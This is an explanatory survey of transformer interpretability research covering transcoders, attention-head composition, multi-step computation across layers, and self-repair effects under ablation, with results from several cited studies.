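Transcoders recover more of a known computation than sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in at least one test. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a testbed with known internal vectors, the vectors a transcoder learned to write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for an SAE's decoder. Bushnaq and colleagues split up the model's own weights instead of replacing the model with something of a different form. In their 67-million-parameter model, this gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than per-layer transcoders or CLTs, but nobody has shown that the advantage holds in a model the size of Haiku.

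### What other groups reproduced

The joint report that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced describes generally sensible graphs in small open models, along with missing pieces and features that nobody could interpret. The replacement score is the share of a graph's influence that researchers can trace to the input tokens instead of to errors. CLTs usually scored higher than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters, but the difference was not dramatic.

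A closer match to the model's outputs did not always improve the graph. When the researchers fine-tuned per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 to imitate the model's predictions, their divergence from the model fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The report also warns that transcoders can break up geometric structures. For example, graphs of addition contain many features for particular combinations of numbers and do not show the curved representation that other methods find.

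Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested a CLT on a known mechanism, the one GPT-2 small uses for the greater-than task. The CLT had 589,824 features, an L0 of 79 and a token accuracy of 59%. On the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", some features promoted later years, as MLP neurons in the known circuit do. But one influential feature promoted much the same years regardless of the starting year, and another affected the answer only when the starting year was 1711. The second looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison of two numbers. However, Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt, and combining several prompts might have produced a cleaner circuit.

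*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) attempted a harder replication. Lindsey and colleagues had found that when Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words of the second line, such as "rabbit", are already active at the line break. Changing those features changed the line's final word, but only if the researchers intervened at the line break. The replication, on open models of up to about 2.6 billion parameters, reproduced the pattern of the intervention result. However, none of its probes found features for planned words at the line break, so it could not confirm the mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues had proposed from their graphs.

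## Composition between distant layers

The attention patterns that attribution graphs leave unexplained often depend on composition, in which a head uses the output of an earlier head, possibly from many layers before. Studying one layer or one head at a time tends to miss composition because the computation is split between the heads.

### Queries, keys and values

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is induction, which in its simplest form takes two heads. A previous-token head at "Sally" reads from "Aunt" and writes that the preceding token was "Aunt". In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Aunt" has a query that matches the key of any position following an "Aunt", so it reads from "Sally" and copies the name. Without the earlier head's output, nothing in the key at "Sally" would mark it as the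 word to copy.

The attention score shows where the earlier head's output comes in. Leaving out a constant scale, the score from position i to position j is xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK is the matrix of the later head's QK circuit. Let w be what the earlier head wrote at each position and r the rest of the stream. Then the score is

(rᵢ + wᵢ)ᵀ W_QK (rⱼ + wⱼ) = rᵢᵀ W_QK rⱼ + rᵢᵀ W_QK wⱼ + wᵢᵀ W_QK rⱼ + wᵢᵀ W_QK wⱼ

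The first term doesn't involve the earlier head. The second, key composition (K-composition), is the large one in the example because wⱼ records the first "Aunt" and rᵢ represents the second. The third is query composition (Q-composition), which the S-inhibition heads use to influence the name movers in the IOI circuit. The last term matters only if the earlier head wrote something relevant at both positions.

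Value composition (V-composition) changes what the later head copies instead of where it reads. If one head moves information from position k to position j, and a later head moves it from j to i, the pair acts like a single head with the attention weight and OV matrix

Σⱼ A″ᵢⱼ A′ⱼₖ and W″_OV W′_OV

where one prime marks the earlier head and two primes the later one. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. Two previous-token heads, for example, form a virtual head that reads from two tokens back. Query and key composition can't be rewritten as an extra head in this way, because they change the attention pattern itself.

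The most important composition in the two-layer, attention-only model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed was K-composition between a previous-token head and the induction heads. Virtual heads contributed little to the model's predictions, though the researchers thought they might matter more in larger models. They later found that a software bug had hidden some of the composition. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that reads from the last several tokens.

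### Counting the routes

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair can compose in three ways. The model has 380,160 possible chains of three heads.

The number of routes between two features also grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Suppose the attention patterns are fixed and the MLPs are left out. Information can pass through any of a layer's 12 heads or stay in the residual stream, so there are 13 ways across each layer. That gives 13⁵ = 371,293 routes across five layers and about 23 trillion across all twelve.

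Graphs built from cross-layer transcoders record only the total across all routes between two features, so they don't show which heads carried the information. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) instead cut the routes at every layer, which they call checkpointing. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer and drew connections only between features in adjacent layers. A connection can still pass through several heads in the same layer, but not through a chain of heads in different layers, and each head's share is easy to calculate.

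A drawback of checkpointing is that connections through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study, because a sparse autoencoder doesn't replace the MLP as a transcoder does. Kamath and colleagues also tried cutting the routes with sparse features for the attention layers' outputs, but errors accumulated from layer to layer and the error terms came to dominate the graphs.

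### Reading connections from the weights

Another way to find composition is to look for it in the weights, without choosing a prompt. An earlier head can influence a later one directly only if the later head reads some of the directions in which the earlier one writes. Elhage and colleagues measured this overlap with the composition score

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

where W is the earlier head's OV matrix and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. R is the later head's QK matrix for K-composition, the transpose of that matrix for Q-composition, and its OV matrix for V-composition. The score is 0 if the later head reads none of the directions that the earlier one writes. If each component uses a single direction, as neurons do, C is the absolute cosine between the two directions.

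If one component's directions were rotated at random, the average of C² would be exactly 1/d, where d is the dimension of the residual stream. A chance score in GPT-2 small, where d = 768, is therefore about 0.036. The score measures selective overlap, so two components that used all 768 directions equally would score no better than chance, even though they would overlap completely.

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) applied the composition score to pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had shown to interact on the IOI task. These pairs did not reliably score higher than a random head would. The connections became visible only after Merullo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 parts. One part of an S-inhibition head in layer 8 then scored five standard deviations above the average part for its connection to a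 name mover in layer 9. Just two parts of a duplicate-token head in layer 3 connected it to the S-inhibition heads, four or more layers later. The method found no such narrow channel for K-composition between previous-token and induction heads.

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the model used these channels. Deleting the highest-scoring part of a single S-inhibition head generally reduced the name mover's preference for the right name by 7% to 14%, although one of the four heads showed little effect. They then replaced a head's output with multiples of one part's output direction. Moving one way along that direction made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. The channel therefore carries a position in a list rather than a particular name.

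### A map of seven models

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) calculated the score for every possible connection in seven models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B. Averaged over the three kinds of composition, 70% to 89% of each model's head pairs scored more than two standard deviations from chance. In randomly initialised models, about 4% to 6% did.

Many of these pairs overlap less than chance. For K-composition in GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs scored above chance and 34% below. For V-composition, 25% scored above and 65% below. In the Pythia models whose training Wang followed, high scores appeared within the first thousand steps and most low ones developed later, so training seems to reduce overlap between some heads as well as increase it between others.

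Because nearly half of all pairs score well above chance, a high score alone doesn't identify a circuit. Wang compared each pair with others of the same kind and the same number of layers apart, and kept only the outliers. In GPT-2 small, this left 1,051 of 28,512 connections, linking 717 pairs of heads. The strongest K-composition input to every induction head came from the same previous-token head in layer 4, which agrees with the standard account of induction.

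About 54% of the linked pairs are at least five layers apart, compared with 42% of all possible pairs. In Wang's counts, 6% of pairs up to five layers apart are linked, and 12% of those seven or more layers apart.

However, Wang judged each pair against others at the same distance, so these rates don't mean that distant heads are more strongly connected than neighbouring ones. With random rotations as the baseline instead, the clearest band of high scores linked heads in layers 2–6 to heads one to three layers later. Distance is also hard to separate from position in a 12-layer model, since any pair ten layers apart must start in layer 0 or 1. Heads in layer 0 have low scores with those in layers 1–7 but high scores with those in layers 10 and 11, which may account for much of the long-range pattern.

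To test the map, Wang divided GPT-2 small's linked heads into communities. One contained 30 heads, including all five induction heads. Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and measured how much better it predicted the copy than the original. Fixing the community's outputs at their averages removed 94.7% of this advantage. Doing the same to similar sets of randomly chosen heads removed a median of 1.9%, and doing it to the five induction heads alone removed 60.8%. Analyzing the weights therefore identified heads that matter for copying but that a search for individual induction heads would miss. The result held in six models, the largest of which was Pythia-2.8B.

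Wang also looked for directions that many heads share. Deleting two of the 4,096 dimensions of Pythia-6.9B's residual stream removed 89.5% of its copying ability. But the same deletion raised the model's loss on ordinary text by 8.6, which means the typical probability of the right token fell by a factor of about 5,000. The directions clearly matter, but the damage is too general to show that they are a channel specifically for copying.

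The map shows what Wang calls "potential connectivity, not traffic", meaning the connections that the weights allow, whether or not the model uses them. A later head may read a direction that the earlier head rarely writes to on real text, or may never attend to the positions where that happens. The score also covers only the direct route through the residual stream, so it leaves out anything an MLP in between does to the information.

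### What frozen attention patterns hide

Researchers usually trace what a model uses on a given prompt by holding its attention patterns fixed. This preserves V-composition, because a chain of OV circuits is a product of matrices when the patterns are fixed. But it removes Q- and K-composition, which act only by changing the patterns.

The original attribution graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt had a strong connection from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but because of this loss, it could not show why the model read from that word and not another. Kamath and colleagues say that for many prompts this choice of word is the crux of the computation.

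They recover the missing part with QK attributions, which expand the attention score as the formula above does, but with one term for every pair of features:

score = Σₐ Σᵦ fₐ gᵦ (dₐᵀ W_QK dᵦ) + terms for biases and errors

Here fₐ is the strength of feature a at the query position, gᵦ is the strength of feature b at the key position, and the d's are the features' directions. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features led the head to attend there.

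For a version of the prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", one large term paired "Mary" at the query position with "token after 'Mary'" at the key position, as in the textbook account of induction. Another paired features for the names of aunts and uncles at both positions, so the heads also attended to "Sue" because it was an aunt's name. In the original prompt, removing the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of the relevant heads stopped Haiku from answering "Sally", and it named generic aunts instead. Kamath and colleagues had to remove these features in 3% to 10% of the model's heads, partly because other heads seemed to compensate when they changed fewer.

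For example, Haiku answers "B" when asked when World War II ended and given the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original graph connected the "B" in the question directly to the "B" in the answer, and would have looked much the same if the model always picked the second option. The QK attributions showed that option B carried the "correct answer" features that attract Haiku's answer-selecting heads.

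Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features in the keys for option B and adding them to the keys for A or C, which changed the model's choice accordingly. They could not fully explain how the model had marked 1945 as correct. The graph pointed to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error terms hid most of what came from other positions.

Sometimes the answer depends on which attention heads attend to a word. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The graph traced both answers back to fairly similar features at the word "banana" and did not clearly show why they differed. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and signalled that the statement was plausible, while another set attended when the colour clashed and signalled that it was not. Replacing "yellow" with "red"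 in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph that adds up the heads would miss this mechanism.

### An unexpected word about Zambia

K-composition can also make a head's attention look arbitrary. Luger and colleagues traced a case in the Claude 3.5 Haiku head that links countries to foreign cities. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The largest term in its QK attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambia feature at "a".

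The word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia, so some earlier component must have put the Zambia feature there. Luger and colleagues found a head in an earlier layer that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and wrote the same Zambia features that the later head read. So the later head was again linking places that don't belong together.

When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as this account predicts. With 51 other African countries the median was 0.27, still much lower than for Ivory Coast, so something else about the original wording must also have contributed. The replacement changed only the query. Removing the earlier head's output would test the composition more directly.

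### Competition between positions

QK attributions explain a position's attention score, but because of the softmax, the attention it receives also depends on the scores of other positions. Suppose a head can attend to only two positions, with scores of 2 and 0. The first receives 88% of the attention. If the second position's score rises to 4, the first receives only 12%, although its own score and every term in its QK attribution are unchanged.

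A head could use this to follow a rule such as "read from a correct answer if there is one, and otherwise from the last name". Kamath and colleagues can calculate positive and negative attributions for every position, but they have to search these by hand for the comparisons that matter. Nearly a year later, Luger and colleagues wrote that such rules would still be "invisible to us", because they had examined only one pair of positions at a time. They don't know how often heads use such rules.

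### Answering in two steps

The examples so far involve one or two links. It is less clear how often models build longer chains, and the answer affects how much researchers miss by studying layers separately.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which a model can answer by first finding John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. As in the Dallas example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the second retrieval uses the result of the first. They left out questions that a model could answer without the song title or without the word "performer", since these might not need the first retrieval.

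To see when each name appeared, they copied an activation into a separate prompt that made the model describe the entity the activation represented. They recovered the middle name at the end of "Imagine" for 46% to 75% of the correctly answered questions. On average, it appeared there before the final answer appeared at the last word.

Biran and colleagues suspected that models sometimes fail because they find the middle name too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. They tested this with back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and reruns the model from there, so that the activation passes through some layers a second time. They used questions that a model got wrong even though it got each fact right separately.

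| Model | Layers | Average layer where the middle name appears | Average layer where the answer appears | Failures that a back-patch at the last word could fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 62% |

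These successes support the idea that some failures come from having too few layers, but the percentages are based on a lenient criterion. Biran and colleagues counted a question as fixed if any choice of source and target layer gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such choices. They present back-patching as a form of analysis because nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

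The table also shows that both steps usually finish by about the middle of the model. In Llama 3 70B, the answer first appears at layer 31 on average, which leaves almost 50 layers after it.

### Whether later layers build on earlier ones

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked what those remaining layers do. They gave Llama 3.1 70B ten school mathematics problems, skipped one layer at a time, and measured how much this changed what each later layer wrote. If Δₗ is what layer l normally adds to the stream and Δ̄ₗ is what it adds after layer s has been skipped, the change is

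D(s, l) = ‖Δₗ − Δ̄ₗ‖ / ‖Δₗ‖

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed what later layers computed. The effect was much smaller for layers in the second half, although skipping one still affected the model's next-token prediction. They also skipped a layer only at earlier tokens, to test whether later tokens relied on its results. For most layers in the second half, this made almost no difference. They concluded that these layers mainly adjust the probabilities for the current token and don't compute intermediate results for other layers to use.

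Harder problems did not seem to use more depth either. For each problem, Csordás and colleagues averaged the positions of the layers that influenced later tokens, weighting each layer by its influence. This average did not rise with the number of steps in a factual question or with the difficulty of a mathematics problem. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model may spread similar computations over more layers.

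On this reading, long chains are rare and extra layers mostly take smaller steps. The results on two-step questions are consistent with this, because the models found both names in roughly the first half of their layers. If this reading is right, researchers could often explain an answer with a few links, and a cross-layer transcoder that merges many late layers would lose little.

The other reading is that long chains exist but involve only a few layers at a time. Csordás and colleagues found some support for this themselves. When they removed one layer's output from the input of a single later layer, most pairs of layers showed little effect, but a few showed a noticeably larger one, and the layers in those pairs were not always close together. Calendar arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B also fits this reading. The addition happens just past the middle of the model and the month appears several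 layers later, so the second half of that model does build on an intermediate result.

D may also understate what late layers contribute. Csordás and colleagues found that from about the middle of Llama 3.1 70B onward, each layer's output is small compared with the residual stream it is added to. Normalisation rescales the whole stream before the next layer reads it, so removing a small output will usually change D only slightly, even if a later head depends on one direction in that output.

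In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure to Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, also using ten mathematics problems. Skipping middle layers caused the largest changes, and later layers were more sensitive to losing the middle layers' output than the outer layers' output. This held even when the researchers skipped a layer only while the model processed the question, so that layer's output must have influenced the answer many tokens later.

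Zhang and colleagues believe that the middle layers turn particular words into general relations. They trained a probe to recognise the pattern in "cat dog dog cat" and tested it on sentences like "oil pig pig oil". The probe transferred best when applied to what the middle layers had added. Their interventions show that later computation depends on these layers, but not which algorithm the layers carry out.

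The two studies differ in emphasis, but their findings are compatible. Late layers can depend heavily on middle layers without producing anything that even later layers need. A typical chain would then have few steps, even when many layers separate them.

A task that seems to require several steps may be solvable without composition between layers. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the IOI task with six names. A model with two heads in a single layer solved it perfectly, although heads in the same layer cannot compose. One head added up the two names, and the other added the right name and subtracted the wrong one. A model with one head in each of two layers did use composition, mostly through queries and keys. The task therefore does not require the multi-stage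 circuit found in GPT-2 small, which is a product of that model's training.

Training may also determine how much depth a model uses. Csordás and colleagues trained 244-million-parameter models from scratch on mathematics problems, and in all of them the later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. The effect was stronger in models that reused the same layers, particularly when training did not require them to predict the question. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on such problems mostly failed to produce this effect.

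## Self-repair: how later components offset a removal

Later components read what earlier ones write, so removing a head also changes the output of everything downstream that relied on it. In many experiments, these changes reduce the damage by favouring the answer the head was supporting, an effect researchers call self-repair. This makes ablation a poor measure of importance, because a head can contribute a great deal and still look dispensable when removed.

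### Measuring the repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit when the experimenter ablates a head, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Output taken from unrelated text usually has a direct effect near zero, so self-repair is roughly the head's original direct effect minus the drop in the logit. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. If the logit rises by 0.1 instead, self-repair is 0.6, more than the head contributed. If the logit falls by 0.8, the result is −0.3, which Rushing and Nanda treat as breakage: later components that depended on the head now work less well. The measure is a net figure, so breakage and repair of equal size would cancel out.

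Different mechanisms can also produce the same drop in a logit when a head is removed. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct token's logit. A later backup component might do nothing unless the head is removed, and then add 0.7. Or a later eraser component might always subtract 0.7 times whatever the head adds. In both cases, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.3.

| Later component | Logit in the intact model | Logit after ablating the head | Drop | Self-repair |
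|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Eraser | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

When a component is removed, the backup takes over its job, whereas the eraser only stops counteracting its output. Most of the debate about self-repair is over which of these happens in language models.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues reported the first case in 2022. When they ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, backup name movers took over. They noted that such heads make it harder to find a complete mechanism, because the circuit found after an ablation differs from the one in the intact model. The negative name movers also lowered the correct name's logit less once the name movers were gone, so there were signs that both backup heads and erasing heads contributed to self-repair.

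Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) also found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, the researchers ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then compared every layer's direct effect before and after. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone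 cuts one off.

The other attention layers contributed almost exactly what they had before. McGrath and colleagues concluded that layers are only loosely coupled, meaning that ablating one affects few later layers. Loose coupling would make it more reasonable to study layers separately, but the evidence covers only direct effects. A layer that lost one of its inputs could pass different information to later layers without changing its own contribution to the logits. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether layer 20 also replaced the features that layer 18 would have supplied.

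Late MLP layers also responded. In the intact model they tended to lower the logit of the most likely token, and after the ablation they lowered it less. The two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable for layer 23 of 32, where a linear relation between the layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of that compensation came from later MLPs lowering the logit less, and new heads contributed little.

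### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample, so Rushing and Nanda ablated one head at a time on general text. They tested Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama 7B. For each head, they averaged the results over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, to make sure they measured the repair of an effect the head actually had.

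Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. When the same head in Pythia-410M was ablated, later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, which raised the correct token's logit. Some heads with sizeable direct effects showed no clear relation between those effects and the damage from removing them. No single repair rate, such as 70%, fits every late head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

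Partial repair harms circuit discovery less than complete repair would. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when an ablation understates their effects. Heads near the cutoff are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

### Rescaling, erasure and copy suppression

Some repair happens without any later head or neuron. In Pythia-160M, attention and MLPs run in parallel, so the heads in the last layer have nothing after them except the final LayerNorm. Ablating one of these heads can still cause self-repair, because removing a write shortens the residual stream and LayerNorm then magnifies what remains. If S and S′ are the numbers LayerNorm divides by before and after the ablation, the change in the logit is

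Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

The first term is the repair. If S/S′ is 1.02 and the correct token leads another by 10 logits, rescaling adds 0.2 logits to that lead, which can be a considerable part of one head's contribution.

For one last-layer head, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the tokens tested with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Some of the repair therefore depends on the experimenter's choice of replacement. Across many layers and models, Rushing and Nanda estimated that LayerNorm offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough. The raw ratios were so extreme that they had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100% before averaging.

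Neurons account for more of the repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked for the neuron that compensated most on each token. That neuron usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation, like the eraser in the table. They call this anti-erasure. In Llama 7B, where each layer has 11,008 neurons, the single most helpful neuron often made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect.

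The neurons that contribute most to self-repair vary from token to token. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair. Roughly 40% of the last layer's neurons also changed by small amounts that partly cancelled out, so a short list of neurons doesn't describe the whole response.

Attention heads can erase too. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 10. If earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that token's logit. This behavior, called copy suppression, accounts for 76.9% of the head's impact. It leads to self-repair because ablating the heads that were copying a name too confidently leaves this head less to suppress. In a narrow task, copy suppression explained 39%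 of the self-repair.

### Layers that oppose their predecessors

If erasure explains much of self-repair, it should also appear in models that nobody has ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for it in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* by comparing the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to partly oppose the output of the layer just before it. The cosine similarity between the two outputs averaged about −0.2 and reached −0.4 in places. Layers further apart did not oppose each other like this.

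Patrawala and colleagues then tested whether a layer responds to the previous layer or both respond to something else. In Llama 3.1 8B, they scaled one layer's output between zero and twice its normal size and measured what the next layer wrote. The next layer's opposition to that output grew almost linearly with the output's size. When they removed the output completely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, especially early in the model. This resembles self-repair, but they caution that such a large change puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, and that a separate mechanism may be responsible.

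A linear approximation of the next layer's response showed that the layer cancels some directions in its input almost completely, adding about one unit in the opposite direction for each extra unit it receives, and reinforces others by about half. Ablating the first layer therefore removes some output that the next layer would have nearly cancelled and some that it would have strengthened.

Researchers first found self-repair in GPT-2, which lacks this pattern of opposition between neighbours, so the pattern can't be the only source of self-repair. But it shows that standing opposition is common in more recent models.

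### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that standing opposition fully explains self-repair. In their account, the components that seem to compensate after an ablation were already responding to the removed signal in the intact model, by a fixed amount per unit of signal. Ablating at only one strength can't reveal this, so they varied the strength.

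Researchers asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B whether short factual statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in one detail and had the opposite answer. In each model, the researchers identified a core of one or two neurons. Replacing the core's activations with their values on the partner statement reduced the right answer's average lead over the wrong one by 53% to 57%.

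The dose λ describes how much of the difference between the two statements the core still carries. If a is a core neuron's activation on the original statement, a′ its activation on the partner and m the midpoint between them, the experimenter sets the neuron to

m + (λ/2)(a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value.

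Ordinary ablations also apply a dose on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero is a dose of −1.5 for the true statement, which is more than a complete swap. For the false statement it is a dose of +1.5, which strengthens the signal the ablation was meant to remove. If the activations were 4 and 2 instead, zero ablation would be a dose of −3 for the true statement. Mean ablation has a similar problem for individual pairs, although its average dose is near zero when the reference data are balanced. These uncontrolled doses could explain some of the noise in earlier measurements.

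To measure a later unit's contribution at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement at the matching dose, and recorded how much the right answer's lead fell. A positive contribution E means that the unit supports the right answer, and a negative one that it opposes it. Between doses of −1 and 1, they found that

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call the unit a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning its contribution rises as the core's signal falls. They call it a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on.

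For one neuron in layer 27 of Qwen, the fitted line is E = −1.79 − 1.16λ, where E is the neuron's effect on the right answer's lead, in logits, and λ is the dose of the core's signal. The neuron lowers the lead by 2.95 logits in the intact model (λ = 1), by 1.79 at a dose of 0, and by 0.63 at a dose of −1. An experimenter who removed the core's signal would measure 1.16 logits of apparent repair from this neuron, although it still lowers the lead and follows the same fitted line.

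Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions downstream of the cores, each either a neuron or a small part of an MLP or attention head. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. The models' weights partly predict the size of γ. Directions that read more strongly from the core's output direction tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. However, this measure predicts a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well, so it isn't specific to compensation.

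They then repeated the experiment on the IOI circuit, using two of the name movers in layer 9 of GPT-2 small as the core. Ten heads of the published circuit are in later layers, where the intervention can affect them. Seven of these followed the law, and all seven were counterweights: five backup name movers, a regular name mover from layer 10 and the copy-suppression head. The copy-suppression head had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. None of the circuit's other heads, which the intervention cannot affect, had a reliable slope.

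Two of the three exceptions, both backup name movers, barely responded. The third, the other negative name mover, had a curved response, apparently because it depends on both the copy-suppression head and the core. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled both, a straight line explained 97% of the variance, up from 41%.

Ahmad and colleagues found that LayerNorm accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation, compared with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported. The figures don't conflict, because they measure different quantities. The 4.5% is a share of the change in one unit's contribution, and Ahmad and colleagues checked only three neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They also swapped the core's activation instead of deleting it, which doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream. They accept that LayerNorm matters when a component is deleted. A single law for counterweights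 therefore doesn't cover everything that looks like self-repair in an ordinary ablation.

The evidence from larger models also comes from a single true/false task, measured at one token. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". Units whose weights are less clearly linked to particular words could compensate differently, and the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for the rest of the model.

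### Dormant until needed, or always responding

A counterweight can look exactly like a backup in an ordinary ablation. On the older view, a backup is inactive until the main component fails. In the hypothetical example below, both units contribute nothing in the intact model and 1 logit after a full swap.

| Dose λ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight, E = 0.5 − 0.5λ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
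| Backup that switches on below zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Weakening the core's signal by intermediate amounts distinguishes a counterweight from a dormant backup. A counterweight starts to respond as soon as the signal weakens, whereas a dormant backup should stay at its resting level until the signal falls below some threshold.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines using doses of 1, 0 and −1 before measuring the response at 0.5 and −0.5. In the true/false task, the predictions were off by a median of 9% of each direction's range. In the IOI task, only two of 40 averages differed from the predictions by more than two standard errors, both for the copy-suppression head. These results favour a gradual response, but not necessarily an exactly linear one, because a slightly curved line predicted the intermediate doses better in the true/false task. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels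 off in most units.

The curves are averages over hundreds of prompts, so they could look smooth even if a backup switched on abruptly, at a different dose for each prompt. A stricter test would look at prompts individually. The experiment by Patrawala and colleagues gives some evidence against abrupt switching, since they plotted the opposition between neighbouring layers for single tokens and found it nearly linear. But they tested whole layers, and the backup name movers need the same test.

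The word "counterweight" can also suggest more opposition than there is. A negative γ means that a unit contributes more when the core contributes less, not that it opposes the right answer. For example, one direction in a Mistral attention head has an "own" term of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it supports the right answer in the intact model and supports it slightly more after a swap.

Rushing and Nanda note that backup name movers sometimes move names on general text without any ablation. These heads also start moving names on the IOI task if an experimenter gives them the residual stream that the regular name movers read. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the regular name movers, which come earlier, usually remove the need for the backups to act.

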